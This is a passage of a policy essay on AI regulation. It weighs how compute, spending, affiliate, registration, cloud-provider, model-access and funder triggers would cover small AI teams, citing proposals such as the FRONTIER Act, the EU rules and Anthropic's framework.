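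Kumar and Manning's method also suggests that each tenfold cut in the threshold would add roughly the same number of models. In the years they studied, models ten times as large received 8 to 12.6 times as much computing in total. Each also took ten times as much computing to train, so every tenfold range of size contained about the same number of models. They forecast that about 15 new models a year will use at least a tenth as much computing as the largest run so far. If the pattern held, lowering the threshold to a hundredth would raise the number to about 30.

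The pattern may make enforcement look more manageable than it is, because it comes from a database of notable models, which omits most small ones. Of the 324 models that Epoch AI found above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 met its criteria for notability. At lower levels of compute, the records become useless for this purpose. To cover the academics after a week of experiments, the threshold would have to be about 10^21 FLOP. That much compute costs $1,400, and nobody knows how many people train models of that size.

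The right threshold also depends on which mistakes a government would rather make. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between burdening a harmless company with an audit and letting a dangerous one escape it. They warn that a small start-up may drop a product if it can't afford even a basic audit. A lower threshold makes this more likely unless it comes with lighter duties.

### Combined triggers

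A law can combine several triggers. If a developer must meet all of them, the law covers fewer developers than any one trigger would. If meeting any one is enough, it covers more.

The best existing proposal combines a compute test with a financial one. Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, a developer has duties only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute test excludes a supermarket chain with huge revenue, and the spending test includes a rich laboratory that has no customers yet. The rules would apply to both Anthropic and its main competitors, so the company has an interest in how the thresholds affect those competitors.

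The FRONTIER Act's upper levels would not cover a laboratory without customers, because they require revenue as well as spending. Anthropic's version would still not cover the 30-person start-up, because it spends too little. A spending threshold of $250 million a year would cover the start-up without affecting the academics or the two teams that build on existing models.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, objected in October that the bill Anthropic had drafted from this framework would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" as 10^25 FLOP became ordinary. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. Kumar and Manning's forecast supports his claim if compute is the only test. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as putting the framework's ideas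 into legal form. If the bill keeps the framework's financial thresholds, a start-up below those thresholds could train a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under the bill.

Combined triggers place no burden on the smallest teams, which never meet them, but they do burden companies growing towards the threshold. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, asks whether a new laboratory could understand its duties, budget for them and fulfil them before its money ran out. A company could pay for an assessment but might have to wait months for one of the few licensed assessors. The FRONTIER Act requires continuing assessment only at its top level, so a start-up would have years to prepare.

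### Counting affiliates

A financial threshold has to count affiliates, or a company could avoid it by dividing its research among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act has the most complete financial threshold among current American texts, which totals revenue and AI spending over 36 months. If a large company owned the 30-person start-up, the parent's money would count and the start-up could have the heaviest duties.

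This adds no burden for independent teams. A small subsidiary may have more paperwork than an independent rival of the same size, but it can usually rely on its parent's lawyers. The three-year period also makes it harder to stay under the threshold by moving spending from one year to the next. At $300 million a year, the independent start-up would spend $900 million over three years, just below the bill's $1 billion threshold.

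Affiliation normally depends on control, so the law would probably treat a start-up as separate from a large company that supplied it with money, chips or early access to a model without controlling it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumes that regulators would also supervise companies in "compute partnerships" with the largest firms. Legislators who wanted to cover these arrangements would have to define them, since ordinary ownership tests would miss many.

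### Thresholds that change on schedule

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A government that wants to follow the most capable models has to raise it, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP should then reach 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. If the government instead wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of three to ten each year, the same threshold should drop to between 10^23 and 10^24 in two years.

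Kumar and Manning studied a threshold that would rise automatically, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a likely range of 6 to 35, so officials would have a fairly steady workload. Because the threshold would move further out of small teams' reach every year, they would have no compliance costs, but it would also never cover a small team that reached a dangerous ability some years after the leaders.

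A falling threshold would eventually cover the academics. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, it would fall to what their eight chips can compute in a week after about eight years if methods improved threefold a year, or just under four years if they improved tenfold. It would then also cover everyone else with a similar machine, which is the kind of expansion that critics of AI regulation predict.

Current laws rely on periodic review, rather than a formula, to update their thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU can update its threshold but has no automatic way to calculate a new one, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The FRONTIER Act's reviews, held every two years, can only raise its thresholds, so they would not help a government that needed to lower them. If methods improved tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given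 ability would fall a hundredfold between reviews.

A law could serve both purposes with two thresholds. The higher one would rise with the frontier and trigger expensive duties such as audits. The lower one would fall as methods improved and trigger only a simple registration requirement.

### Registration without permission

Under registration, a developer tells the government who it is and what it plans to train. Belfield proposes such advance notice for frontier runs. Bommasani and colleagues' point about timing supports the idea, since a developer normally estimates its compute while preparing a budget.

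Proposals for international limits on AI differ widely on where monitoring should start. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight, four of which set thresholds. Depending on the proposal, governments would begin to license or monitor training at 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP and ban it at 10^24 to 10^27. For hardware, the lowest monitoring threshold is 16 H100s, in MIRI's agreement, while two other proposals would start at about 100 and 1,000. Even the strictest of these would miss the academics, whose machine is half the size of MIRI's limit and would need about five weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP.

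A two-page notice for a run above 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $140,000 in computing, would take a small team an afternoon, and a small office could handle several hundred notices a year. The burden on the team would be far greater if it had to wait for an answer before starting. Belfield expects advance notice to develop into compulsory risk assessments and possibly official approval of each frontier run, and a small team asked to register may reasonably worry about the same progression. The legislature could reduce that worry by stating in the law that developers may begin as soon as they have filed, and by requiring a new vote to change this.

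Registration would cover the start-up and give officials a list of people to contact if a new danger appeared. It would miss most teams that build on existing models unless the law counted the original developer's training toward the threshold. Thousands of hobbyists might then have to register.

### Officials who can add and exempt

The European Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, a power meant for models that are more important than their compute suggests. Among other things, it may consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The power could reach the six people with a modified open model if they released something unusually capable.

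Designation is less predictable for small teams than a compute threshold, because they can calculate their compute in advance but can't know whether a panel of scientists will flag their model. An official might also designate a team after it has released its model, when it is too late for a duty to take care during training to have any effect.

The power also depends on officials knowing which models to examine. Caputo points out that the EU's system works most easily when a few well-known companies produce all the leading models, because officials can examine each new release. If progress comes from cheaper techniques and many more developers, they will have too many models to check. Caputo therefore expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the law's wording suggests, because it gives officials a definite place to start. Even without the threshold, they will notice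 a start-up with $1 billion from investors, but they may miss a group of six that publishes its weights under a pseudonym.

Brundage and colleagues suggest the opposite power, under which technically skilled regulators could quickly exempt low-risk developers. This would make a low threshold much more tolerable. An exemption that took three months would be little help to a small team, so the law might grant one automatically when officials missed a short deadline.

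Neither power covers the academics. The Commission can designate a model, but the academics have only a training method, and the EU law also exempts scientific research.

### Duties on cloud companies

Small teams depend on suppliers, and a government may find it easier to supervise a few dozen suppliers than thousands of customers. Cloud companies are the best example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates using their billing records as possible today and stricter identity checks as feasible soon. These checks would resemble those banks make and would cover a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose.

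The most promising version, which the paper credits to Egan and Heim, would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. The provider would not need to read the customer's code or data. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s, so a warning at a tenth of the threshold would come after about 700,000 chip-hours. The start-up would reach that point about ten days into its main run. If the academics rented their eight chips for a week, they would use 1,344 chip-hours and receive no warning.

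This is a light burden for small teams, at least while the warning level stays high. They would have to prove their identity, and a few legitimate customers might wait longer for a machine. The burden would grow if providers refused small customers to avoid legal trouble, much as banks sometimes close accounts that are expensive to check.

Belfield would go further and let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted regulation. Anyone who needed 3,000 chips would find that hard to avoid. But his proposals depend on greater compute continuing to drive AI progress, and he acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for them. Cloud rules also don't cover machines that teams own, and each provider sees only its own share of a customer's work. To find a customer's total use, providers or the government would have to combine the providers'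 records, which would create a sensitive database of who is doing AI research.

### Duties on companies that sell model access

A ten-person team building a research assistant uses very little computing of its own, so cloud records would reveal almost nothing about it. The company that supplies the team's model knows much more. Yet *Beyond Training* finds that none of the compute rules it examined imposes any duty for running a finished model.

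*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly complains that existing laws and company policies set requirements for developers as their models become more capable, but barely address who may use those capabilities. The paper proposes several levels of access, which could reuse the capability tests developers already run. Under such a system, anyone might use the ordinary version of a model, but a customer who wanted help with sensitive work, such as automating AI research, would first have to prove their identity and show what precautions they took.

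This would reach small teams without making them regulated developers, and the supplier could withdraw access if something went wrong. Anthropic already decides informally who gets access, as when it gave Physical Superintelligence early access.

A supplier's refusal could seriously harm a team without a reputation or friends at a large company. The supplier might also be the team's competitor, with a commercial reason to call its research too risky. Published criteria and an outside appeal would help, but a cautious supplier could still reject anyone unusual. A team that lost access could move to an open model a few months behind the frontier, where no supplier can check or refuse it.

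### Duties on funders

Funders are the only suppliers likely to know about the academics' project before it begins. The strongest precedent is the NIH's funding rule on gene splicing. A public agency that paid for the eight chips could similarly require the academics to describe their project and report any unexpectedly large gain in efficiency.

For the start-up, the equivalent would be to require investors to confirm that a company training large models had registered before they put $100 million or more into it. Investors would already be examining the company's plans, so this would add little work. The frontier laws in California, New York and the EU have no such requirement for investors.

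A reporting condition would take the academics perhaps a day of paperwork. Requiring approval would burden them much more and might achieve little. A biology committee could usually tell from a proposal which genes a laboratory meant to combine, but a committee reading the academics' proposal could not tell whether a method that halved the computing for a small model would work on a large one. It would have to approve nearly everything or delay much harmless research. And if the academics bought the chips with their own savings, they would have no funder to ask for approval.
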